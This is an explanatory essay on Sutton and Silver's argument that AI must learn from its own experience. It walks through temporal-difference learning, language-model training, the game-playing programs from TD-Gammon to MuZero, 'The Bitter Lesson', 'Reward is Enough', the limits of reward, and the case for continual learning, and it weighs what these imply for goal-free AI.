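# The reinforcement-learning case that AI must learn from experience, and what it implies for giving up autonomous agents

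## Reinforcement learning, agents and what the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with learning by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on how things turn out, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The approach is decades old, and its best-known success is AlphaGo, the program that beat the strongest human Go players in 2016 and 2017. Some of the field's leading researchers now claim that AI can get past what people already know only by acting and learning from what happens.

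Most of the AI that people use today began by learning to predict human writing, so the claim is partly a criticism of how the industry works. It also matters for safety, because some researchers who worry about losing control of AI want to build systems that pursue no goals of their own. If the RL view is right, that might mean doing without the most capable kind of AI.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, Sutton's doctoral advisor at the University of Massachusetts, worked out much of the theory of reinforcement learning from the early 1980s on. They shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. ACM (2025), which gives the award, named temporal-difference learning (explained below) as their foremost contribution. David Silver, the main figure behind AlphaGo, is a former doctoral student of Sutton's and led RL research at Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's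 *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Sutton and Silver now run their own companies. Constantin (2026) reported in July that Sutton had founded Oak Lab, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. The essay *Era of Experience* (2026) profiles Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence.

### The parts of an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses how to act on them in pursuit of a goal. Everything outside the agent is its environment. Suppose a woman has just moved to a new town and must catch the 8:15 train every morning. She is the agent, and the streets, traffic lights and railway are her environment. The state is what she can tell about her situation at any moment, such as that she is at the bridge and it is 8:05. For simplicity, she gets a reward of 1 if she catches the train, 0 if she misses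 it, and nothing on the way.

Her policy is her rule for acting. For example, if it is past eight when she reaches the post office, she cuts through the park. Her value function is her estimate of how much reward will follow from each state, which with these rewards is her chance of catching the train. Reward and value are easy to confuse. She gets no reward for being on the bridge, but being there at five past eight has a high value because she usually catches the train from there.

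She also builds a world model, a learned sense of what will happen and what her own actions would cause. She learns that the park path comes out behind the station, and that the level crossing stays shut for three minutes when a freight train passes. With that knowledge she can compare two routes without walking either.

The rewards alone would teach her very little of this. She learns about the level crossing whether or not she catches the train. Sutton made the same point in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether reward carries enough information to learn from (*Richard Sutton*). Sutton's standard agent has a policy, a value function, a world model and a perception component that works out the current state. It learns the world model from everything it senses, of which reward is a small but crucial part.

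Learning by trial and error has a particular difficulty. A commuter who always takes the best route she has found so far will never discover a better one, but if she keeps trying new streets, she will miss trains. RL researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and it has no general solution. A learner who copies a neighbour's route avoids the problem but will never do better than the neighbour.

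The mathematical framework for reinforcement learning (RL) is the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves from state to state, receives a reward after each move and tries to maximize its total reward over the long run. The older theory of these processes assumed that the agent fully knows the process. As ACM explains, RL drops that assumption, so the environment and the rewards may both be unknown at the start, which is why its methods apply so widely. The framework also doesn't specify what the reward should be. People or evolution must determine that separately, and it could be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, finding nuts.

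Sutton's lecture slides define "experience" narrowly, as the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world (Sutton, in *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*). By that definition, even a very long list of correct answers prepared in advance is not experience.

### Learning before the outcome is known

How should the commuter revise her estimates? She could wait until she reaches the platform, see whether the train is there, and then adjust her estimate for every place she passed. Temporal-difference learning does it sooner. Each time she moves from one state to the next, she applies this update:

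V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the state she has just left, and s′ is the state she has just reached.
- V(s) and V(s′) are her current estimates of their values.
- r is the reward she received on the way from one to the other.
- γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much. At γ = 1 delay makes no difference.
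- α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, is the step size: how far to move the old estimate towards the new evidence.
- The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side".

The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between what she expected at s and what she expects after going one step further.

Suppose she gives herself an even chance when she is at her front door at eight o'clock, so V(s) = 0.50. She walks briskly, the lights are green, and she reaches the bridge at five past. From there she usually makes it, so V(s′) = 0.70. She has received no reward yet (r = 0), delay doesn't matter (γ = 1), and she adjusts her estimates in small steps (α = 0.1). The new value of the front door is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.70 − 0.50) = 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.52.

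She has learned something while the train is still several minutes away. She can use her estimate at the bridge in place of the outcome because it already reflects what tends to happen next.

Suppose her bag splits open on the station steps and she misses the train. Missing the train lowers the bridge's value from 0.70 to 0.63, while the front door's value stays at 0.52. If she had waited for the final result and applied it directly to the front door, that estimate would have dropped to 0.45, even though the first part of the walk went well. Temporal-difference learning makes the correction closer to where the problem occurred.

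The drawback is that the update relies on V(s′), which is itself only an estimate. If the 0.70 is badly wrong, the error passes back to the estimate for the front door. In the simple case of a fixed policy and a separate table entry for every state, the estimates provably converge on the true values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. That guarantee does not hold in general when large neural networks replace the table.

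The method matters most when the outcome is very far off. Patel asked Sutton about someone founding a company, where the payoff may come once in ten years. Sutton compared this to chess, where taking an opponent's piece doesn't itself win the game but raises the player's prediction of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that caused it. On this account, a founder who feels the company's prospects improve gets the same kind of signal years before any money arrives.

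### How developers make a large language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts from the other end. Developers gather an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then adjust the model so that it gives a high probability to whichever token actually comes next. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity that this pretraining maximises as the average, over the texts in the collection, of

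Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token xₜ in view of the tokens before it, added up along the text. If a sentence runs "the train leaves at noon" and the model gave "noon" a probability of 0.2, training pushes that number up. It makes no difference whether any train left at noon. Nor does the model's guess affect what comes next, since the rest of the sentence was there all along. Pretraining of this kind has no actions with consequences in it, and no reward.

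Pretraining produces a model with very broad knowledge that often doesn't do what a user asks. Developers then train it on sample instructions paired with good responses, and many go on to use human ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model writes several responses to the same request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, is trained to predict those rankings. Developers then tune the language model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. In an early test, people preferred models tuned this way to much larger ones that had only had pretraining. This is formally reinforcement learning, but the reward is a prediction of how people would rate an answer, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to find out what would happen if a user acted on it.

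The most recent stage is RL on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why its developers chose this over human feedback: every task in their training set had an unambiguous automatic check, so they did not need a reward model, whose errors might overwhelm the training signal. They used a variant of GRPO, a common algorithm. The model makes, for example, eight attempts at one problem, and each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two right attempts, which scored 0.75 above the average, more likely, and the six wrong ones, which scored 0.25 below it, less likely. The group's average serves as the baseline that a learned value function provides in classic RL.

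If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why pretraining still matters so much. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, compares RL to a sculptor because RL reshapes attempts that the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that the model never makes. This limit counts against the RL camp for a single round of training, but it counts less over many rounds, because success on easier problems changes what the model will try on harder ones.

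Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from bigger models alone. Current language models therefore learn from both human data and trial and error. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that trial and error helps. The disagreement is about how much it can achieve within such narrow tasks, and whether human text is the right starting point.

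### Four claims that tend to travel together

Sutton and those who agree with him are often taken to hold a single position. It is really four:

- AI needs experience of its own to exceed human knowledge.
- Intelligence consists in achieving goals.
- Humanity should accept being succeeded by AI.
- To forgo autonomous agents is to give up the main path to intelligence.

The claim about experience is empirical. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people, in isolation, "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics. If a system trained only on human data kept making real discoveries, that would be evidence against their claim.

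The claim about goals is closer to a definition. Sutton takes it from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he was still arguing for it in Shanghai in July 2026. *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, by the Chinese journalist 金 (2026), reports that Sutton said there that language models are limited because they have no goals.

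According to Sutton's slides, most AI programs before about 1985 solved problems and answered questions without sensing or acting, and a 1995 textbook then made the agent its unifying theme. Anyone may define AI in terms of agents, but the definition only determines what to call a system that predicts and explains without having goals. It leaves open whether such a system could find a new drug.

Succession means the passing of power and resources from humans to AI systems or to AI-augmented humans. Sutton thinks it is inevitable and encourages people to feel positively about it. These are separate judgements, and many people could accept the forecast and dread it. Accepting the forecast also doesn't require accepting Sutton's other views. Patel agreed with his whole argument that succession is coming, but still wanted to shape the values of the AI that takes over and defended human text as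 the place to start. The case for learning from experience can also be made without arguing for succession, as Silver and Sutton do.

The claim that AI cannot advance without agents became pressing when Yoshua Bengio, also a Turing Award winner, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without goals of its own. The claim follows from AI's need for experience only if agents alone can have experience. That premise is close to true by definition for Sutton, who defines experience as what an agent gets from its own interaction with the world. Yet a chemist could run an experiment and developers could train a purely predictive system on the result. The system would then have learned a fact that no human knew before the experiment, without having pursued any goal. Sutton's definition does not settle whether a system that learns this way could keep pace with an agent that chooses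 and runs its own experiments.

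## 1988 to 2021: game-playing results and the general claims drawn from them

Much of the RL camp's confidence comes from board games. Games make it easy to test whether a program plays better after training on experts' games or after practising against itself. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, made this comparison with backgammon in the early 1990s, DeepMind made it with Go in 2017, and both found that the self-play program played better.

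### A backgammon program that practised against itself

In 1988 Sutton published TD(λ), a general form of temporal-difference learning. Tesauro used it to train a neural network called TD-Gammon and reported the results in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995).

Backgammon was hard for the programs of the time. There are 21 possible dice throws and about 20 legal moves for each, so a program must consider several hundred continuations for every turn it looks ahead. It can't search far and has to evaluate positions instead. TD-Gammon's network estimated the chances of each result from a given position. The program played both sides, using these estimates to score every legal move and choose the best one. After each move, the algorithm made the usual temporal-difference correction to the previous estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, set how strongly that correction also applied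 to the estimates for earlier positions.

The network started with random settings, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, while games between people usually take 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces reached a strong intermediate level, about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Neurogammon also used hand-designed features, which are numbers describing things that experts look for, such as the strength of a blockade.

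Tesauro then gave the self-taught network the same features, and it became much stronger than Neurogammon. In 1991 version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. It had practised on 1.5 million games, according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*. In 1998 the reigning world champion beat the program by only 8 points over 100 games.

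TD-Gammon also changed how people play backgammon. For about 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong position next turn. The program's analysis showed that another move was better. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and slotting almost disappeared.

This is good evidence that self-play can beat imitation when both have the same information about the board. But it is weaker evidence that a program can do without human knowledge, because the versions that played nearly as well as the champions relied on hand-designed features. Tesauro also thought that backgammon itself had helped, because the dice made the network explore positions it would not have chosen and ensured that even random games ended. He expected that chess and Go would need an artificial source of randomness.

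### AlphaGo Zero and the network trained on human games

To build the first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one network to predict human experts' moves and then improved it with reinforcement learning. It trained a second network to predict the winner from any position, using games the program had played against itself. A search procedure looked ahead by using the first network to choose moves to examine and the second to evaluate the resulting positions. One version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

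For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind left out the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The program plays against itself. Before every move it runs 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
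2. The search returns more often to moves that look promising. The share of its visits that each move gets gives a new set of probabilities (π), which is usually much better than p.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result (z), which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, and the improved network plays the next games.

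In symbols, training reduces this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicted the winner correctly. The second, a sum over all the moves, is small when the network's move probabilities agree with those of the search. The third keeps the network's internal settings (θ) from growing too large.

If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 but the search, after looking ahead, devotes 60% of its simulations to that move, training pushes the 0.1 up towards 0.6. In later games the network suggests the move straight away, so the search can look further ahead. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns by imitating the moves it chooses after searching. DeepMind also added random noise to the search so that the program would try unusual moves, much as Tesauro had expected.

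AlphaGo Zero started from random play and played 4.9 million games in about three days of training. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the original match and won by 100 games to 0. DeepMind (2017) announced that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded more generally in *Nature* that systems built on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

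The two programs also had different networks, so the 100–0 score does not cleanly test that conclusion. Silver and colleagues measured the difference in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A more modern type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two old networks into one added about 600 more. Either change would also have helped a program that learned from people.

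For a fairer comparison, they also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict expert moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It picked the expert's move in 60.4% of test positions, a record at the time. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting human professionals' moves and the winners of their games, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

This is because the two networks were learning to match different targets. The imitator's target was the move a person had played, good or bad, so a perfect imitator would reproduce people's mistakes along with their strengths. AlphaGo Zero's target came from looking ahead and from the results of games, so the target improved whenever the program did.

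This is strong evidence against imitation alone, but it doesn't show that human data is a bad place to start. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. It still went far beyond human play, beating top professionals 60 games to 0 online in January 2017. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, later beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Its rating was 5,185, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, so most of the improvement over that version came without giving up human data. Today's language models, which learn first from human text and then by trial and error, are more like AlphaGo Master than like the pure imitator.

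AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and then dropped some for variations nobody had known. But it was slow to learn "ladders", long chains of threatened captures that human beginners learn about almost at once.

### From Go to other games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed most of what was specific to Go and applied the resulting program, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In 100 games of shogi against Elmo, another champion program, it won 90 and lost 8. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which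 ones to examine. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The training time is a poor measure of how much practice it needed, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games.

AlphaZero still used the rules to work out what position would follow each move. In 2019 DeepMind presented MuZero, which learned a world model instead. The model predicted only the reward, the value of the resulting situation and the moves worth considering, because the search did not need a reproduction of the whole board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games.

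| Program | Learned from human games | Hand-designed features | Used the rules to look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo (against Lee Sedol) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | No |

The table makes the trend look more complete than it was. MuZero planned without using the rules, but it still practised in a simulator that applied them perfectly. Someone playing one game of Go an hour, day and night, would need about 560 years to play the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Doina Precup, one of the field's leading researchers, attributes the successes in Go to extensive simulation and computation, and to a clear and specific task, in *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI* (2022).

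The reward was also unusually easy to define, because the rules of Go determine who wins. In self-play, a player always has an opponent of its own strength, which nobody can arrange for a doctor or an engineer. DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm for each game but trained a separate copy from scratch, so the chess copy had no training in Go.

Tesauro wrote in 1995 that the main difficulty in extending these methods beyond games was getting enough practice. A game program can generate as much as it needs, but a program that learns to trade shares may have only a fixed amount of past data, and a robot has to deal with physical objects. The methods therefore extended most naturally to fields where results could be checked as reliably as in a game, such as mathematics, where DeepMind's later program AlphaProof used software that checks proofs.

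### "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019 Sutton drew a lesson from these games and from the rest of AI's history. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, takes little more than a page to make the argument, which has four parts:

- Computation keeps getting cheaper at an exponential rate. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more of it becomes available.
- Search and learning can make use of as much computation as there is. Human knowledge built into a program can't, and it tends to complicate the program in ways that make general methods harder to apply.
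- Researchers' time is limited, so what they spend on one approach they don't spend on the other.
- Built-in knowledge therefore helps at first but later stops paying off, and the breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach.

Sutton supports this with examples from four fields. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with learning added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-written procedures for finding edges and shapes.

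Sutton chose these four striking cases, and a fair test would also count the fields where specialised knowledge still wins. The third step is also only a tendency, since Sutton grants that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they usually do.

The lesson is also not really about experience. The 1997 chess program hardly learned at all, and the speech and vision systems learned from recordings and pictures that people had collected. A developer could accept every step of the argument and decide to train an enormous network on human text. People later disputed whether language models follow the lesson or violate it. Sutton comes closer to the case for experience only at the end, where he says he wants agents that can make discoveries as people do, instead of containing what people have already discovered.

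Within a week, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, objected in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) that general methods hide human design instead of removing it. Image-recognition networks work because people built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. People also choose the network's structure and training method. If a network mistakes a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, developers may fix this by collecting better examples, but Brooks counts that as another way of building in knowledge.

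Brooks also objected to how much data and power neural networks need. Children learn from a handful of examples, while a network may need millions. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and improvements in chips were slowing down. Brooks concluded that relying on ever more computation was unsustainable. That forecast has held up poorly, since companies went on to spend far more on computation and their systems became far more capable.

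The objection about hidden design has held up better. A lot of human ingenuity went into AlphaGo Zero, a program known for doing without human knowledge. Its developers tuned the search and chose a type of network suited to a grid, and their changes in network design were worth around 1,200 Elo points. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a Go position means.

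AlphaZero's results show that at least some of the hidden design was unnecessary. It made no use of the board's symmetry and kept nearly the same settings for all three games, yet it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Sutton had also already allowed for some of this design in his essay, which acknowledges that modern vision networks keep certain built-in assumptions about images.

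A reader who commented under Brooks's essay suggested that knowledge is worth building in if it rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The symmetry of a Go board passes this test because it follows from the rules. The old advice against filling in eyes, which are certain of a player's own empty points, does not clearly pass, because filling them in is nearly always a mistake but not always. Every earlier program excluded these moves. AlphaGo Zero's developers allowed them, and the program learned for itself when to avoid them. On this reading, Sutton is right about expert opinion and Brooks is right about structure, but "The Bitter Lesson" is too short to distinguish the two.

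### "Reward is Enough"

In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton published a bolder claim in the paper "Reward is Enough". A set of lecture slides from the university where Precup teaches, McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, takes the argument step by step:

- Intelligence is a collection of abilities, such as perceiving, remembering, planning and dealing with others.
- AI researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, for example recognising objects or predicting the next word. This has worked well for each one, but it is hard to put the pieces together.
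- Agents have goals, and a reward is a flexible way to represent a goal.
- In a rich enough environment, an agent can't collect much reward without many of these abilities.
- All the abilities of intelligence can therefore be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

AlphaGo is their example. Earlier researchers had treated shape recognition, local tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaGo was trained only to win, and it became good at all three because winning requires them.

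The strength of the claim depends on how "can be understood as" is read. If the phrase only offers a way of describing intelligent behaviour, the claim is safe but not very informative. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how easy such a description can be. For any fixed rule for acting, we can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent follows the rule and −1 whenever it doesn't, and following the rule then maximises reward. But whoever wrote that reward already knew the right action in every situation, so the agent can't discover anything new from it.

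The more interesting reading is a prediction that an agent will become intelligent by getting good enough at collecting a simple reward in a rich enough world. AlphaGo supports this for one small world. The slides acknowledge that most environments used in RL research are not nearly rich enough, and say that the natural world is. They leave the problem of learning efficiently there as a challenge for the field. This is a large problem because nobody can run the natural world millions of times to see what works.

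In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat accused the paper of confirmation bias. He argued that its evidence fits the hypothesis but might fit other explanations equally well, and that its examples depend on representations people had already supplied. The second criticism applies to AlphaGo Zero, whose developers decided in advance what counted as a position and a move. It applies less to MuZero, which learned its own internal representation of a situation, although people still chose its inputs and actions.

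Even if the prediction is true, it shows only that reward is *sufficient*, and something else might be sufficient too. The slides try to exclude the alternatives in a line or two each: learning from a teacher serves the teacher's goals, learning patterns without a teacher gives no reason to choose one action over another, and no dataset is as large or rich as the real world. These are reasons to doubt that other methods would produce a complete agent, but someone who wants a system that only explains and predicts may not want it to choose actions at all. The slides also suggest a milder title, "Interaction + Goals are enough", which still assumes an agent but doesn't require a numerical reward.

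### Whether one number can express every goal

"Reward is Enough" relies on an older idea of Sutton's, the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

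Abel, Dabney and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, tested the idea mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), published the same year as "Reward is Enough". They proved that no reward of the standard kind, called a Markov reward, can express some tasks. A Markov reward depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier.

One of their examples has two situations with two possible actions in each. The designer accepts every plan except choosing action 2 both times, and wants the three acceptable plans to score equally. If "1 then 1" and "1 then 2" score the same, the two actions must earn equal reward in the second situation. If "1 then 1" and "2 then 1" score the same, they must earn equal reward in the first. But then "2 then 2" scores the same as the others, and the agent has no reason to avoid it. The designer can get around this by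 letting the acceptable plans score differently. If action 1 always earns 1 and action 2 always earns 0, the forbidden plan scores lowest.

That workaround fails for other tasks. Suppose a car must drive along two streets in turn, keeping left on both or right on both. For "left, left" to beat "left, right", keeping left on the second street must earn more reward than keeping right. For "right, right" to beat "right, left", it must earn less, so no pair of rewards for the second street can meet both conditions.

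A good reply in defense of the reward hypothesis is that a suitable reward is easy to write if the car's current situation includes a record of which side it chose on the first street. Abel and colleagues accept that rewards can depend on history, but point out that learning becomes much harder as the history grows. They also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward if one exists and correctly report when none does. The McGill slides cite this work as evidence that finding the right reward is sometimes surprisingly easy.

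*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) states the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a goal has to satisfy five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, and the fifth concerns time.

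The first axiom, completeness, requires that any two outcomes can be ranked, with ties allowed. Some philosophers deny that such a ranking always exists. It is unclear how much justice is worth a given amount of happiness, or whether that question has an answer, but a designer who writes down a single reward has to choose one.

Another axiom, independence, rules out some common attitudes to risk. The economist Maurice Allais gave the classic example in 1953. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. If u₀, u₁ and u₅ are the values someone places on nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the first choice requires 0.11u₁ to be greater than 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, and the second requires it to be smaller,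 so no set of values fits both. Many economists say that these people are being irrational. On that view, the reward hypothesis covers the goals that people ought to have but leaves out some that they do have.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) determines when a Markov reward can and can't express three types of task that designers might well want: those with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does (for example, always keeping a way back open).

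These results do little to weaken the claim that reward can produce intelligence. An agent could become extremely capable by pursuing something simple, even if no reward captures everything people care about. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats these as separate questions. The results matter more to people who have to tell a capable agent what to do, because some of what they want may be lost when they express it as a number.

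### Criticism from inside the field

*Three Dogmas*, written by three researchers, two of them at Google DeepMind, presents reinforcement learning as a good candidate for a complete science of intelligent agents. On the reward hypothesis, it advises researchers to keep using rewards, but to know what rewards leave out and stay open to other ways of describing goals. It recommends that the field give up its other two dogmas entirely.

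RL researchers tend to study environments instead of agents. They have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. Abel and colleagues argue that particular learning algorithms don't fill the gap, since each is only one process that might occur inside an agent. This is a problem for the claim that AI needs agents, because without an agreed account of what an agent is, it is hard to say which of its parts are responsible for its abilities, or whether a system with only some of them would be enough.

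The remaining dogma is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. Board games encourage this view, because a program can practise until it plays well enough and then play without learning any more. Abel and colleagues prefer to treat learning as adaptation, which has no natural end. By that standard, even the best game programs did only part of what learning requires. DeepMind trained the larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and then stopped, and the program learned nothing from the 100 games it then played against AlphaGo Master.

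## 2022 to 2026: the case for systems that never stop learning

Developers stop training a language model before they release it, just as DeepMind stopped training AlphaGo Zero before its last match. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of its simple processing units affects the next. Training changes the weights, and developers then freeze them, so they stay the same no matter how many conversations the model has.

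Sutton thinks this rules out full intelligence. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning was continual. He could not see how anyone could claim PhD-level expertise for a system that no longer learns.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's who now runs a company with him, told the same interviewers that developers can do as much training before release as they like. He objects only to ending the training at release. Sutton also expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones instead of learning everything from scratch. Someone could therefore accept the whole case for continual learning and still begin by training a system on human text.

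### A world bigger than any agent

The case rests on the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, which Javed and Sutton called the big world hypothesis in a 2024 paper. Sutton considers this obvious, because the world contains other agents. If two systems are equally complex, neither has room for a complete model of the other, let alone of everything else.

The need for continual learning is supposed to follow in four steps:

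1. An agent can't represent the whole world, so it has to rely on approximations, and severe ones.
2. A severe approximation can't be good everywhere. The best one depends on which part of the world the agent is dealing with.
3. The agent keeps meeting new parts of the world, and the old parts change.
4. It therefore has to keep adjusting its approximations for as long as it operates.

For example, suppose an agent must predict y = x² but can store only two numbers, enough to describe a straight line. A developer who wants one line for all x from 0 to 10 would choose roughly y = 10x − 16.7. If the agent then only encounters x between 3 and 4, that line is wrong by more than 4 throughout that range. An agent that refits the line to that range gets about y = 7x − 12.2, which is never wrong by more than 0.2 there, though it will need another line when it moves on.

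The obvious objection is that an agent with more memory could stop learning. With 20 numbers it could store ten lines, one for each stretch of the curve, and look up the right one. So the conclusion depends on how much bigger the world is than the agent, and on whether that gap closes as computers improve.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that large networks trained on different data come to represent reality in much the same way. If so, training in a rich enough range of simulated worlds might converge on the process that generates the real one, and an agent could move into the real world without further training. Defenders of the big world hypothesis can reply that more computation also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model.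 *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* goes further by treating the agent as part of the environment it has to model, which limits the agent whatever its capacity.

It is hard to deny that no agent can model everything, but it is less certain that agents must therefore keep learning. Go has far too many positions for any network to store, so AlphaGo Zero had to approximate severely, yet with frozen weights it still played better than any human. A severe approximation can therefore be good enough for some tasks, but we can't tell which ones from the hypothesis alone.

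### The objection to synthetic data

Developers who want more training material than people have written often use programs to generate it, and the result is called synthetic data. Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, asked whether synthetic data is the kind of general method that "The Bitter Lesson" recommends, since it turns computation into training data. Sutton called it "a big mistake".

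His own reason is accuracy. A fairly small program has to generate the data, so the data describes only a small world. Such a program can't model what a particular person is thinking now, or how friction and wear will affect a particular robot's motors.

Javed is more concerned about the human labour needed to decide which synthetic data is worth training on. He asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on vacation. A developer who wanted a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, would first have to hire experts to work out what the right synthetic data looks like, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

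Huang answered that developers can measure whether a dataset improves a model, and that the newest self-driving car companies train largely in simulation and do well. Javed replied that a lot of engineers must have built those simulators, found where they differed from real roads and corrected them. He also wants agents to learn in simulators, but in ones they build themselves. An agent with a learned world model can correct it whenever a prediction fails.

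Javed's objection is weaker to the extent that AI systems can write and check training tasks themselves. Sutton's objection doesn't apply where people know the rules exactly. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from computer-generated games, and Sutton said this line of work made him feel vindicated. He explains that in Go we know what position follows each move, and that in mathematics the proof-checking language Lean plays the same role. His objection is therefore persuasive for robots and for dealing with people, but weak for mathematics and much of programming.

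### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

One reason developers don't leave training switched on is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights hold many pieces of knowledge, so changing them to fit a new example can damage what the network learned earlier. According to Javed, updating a whole model on one new example causes this damage.

The other obstacle is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. A person with the first problem would lose their French while studying Spanish, whereas a person with loss of plasticity might keep their French but be unable to learn another language after a dozen.

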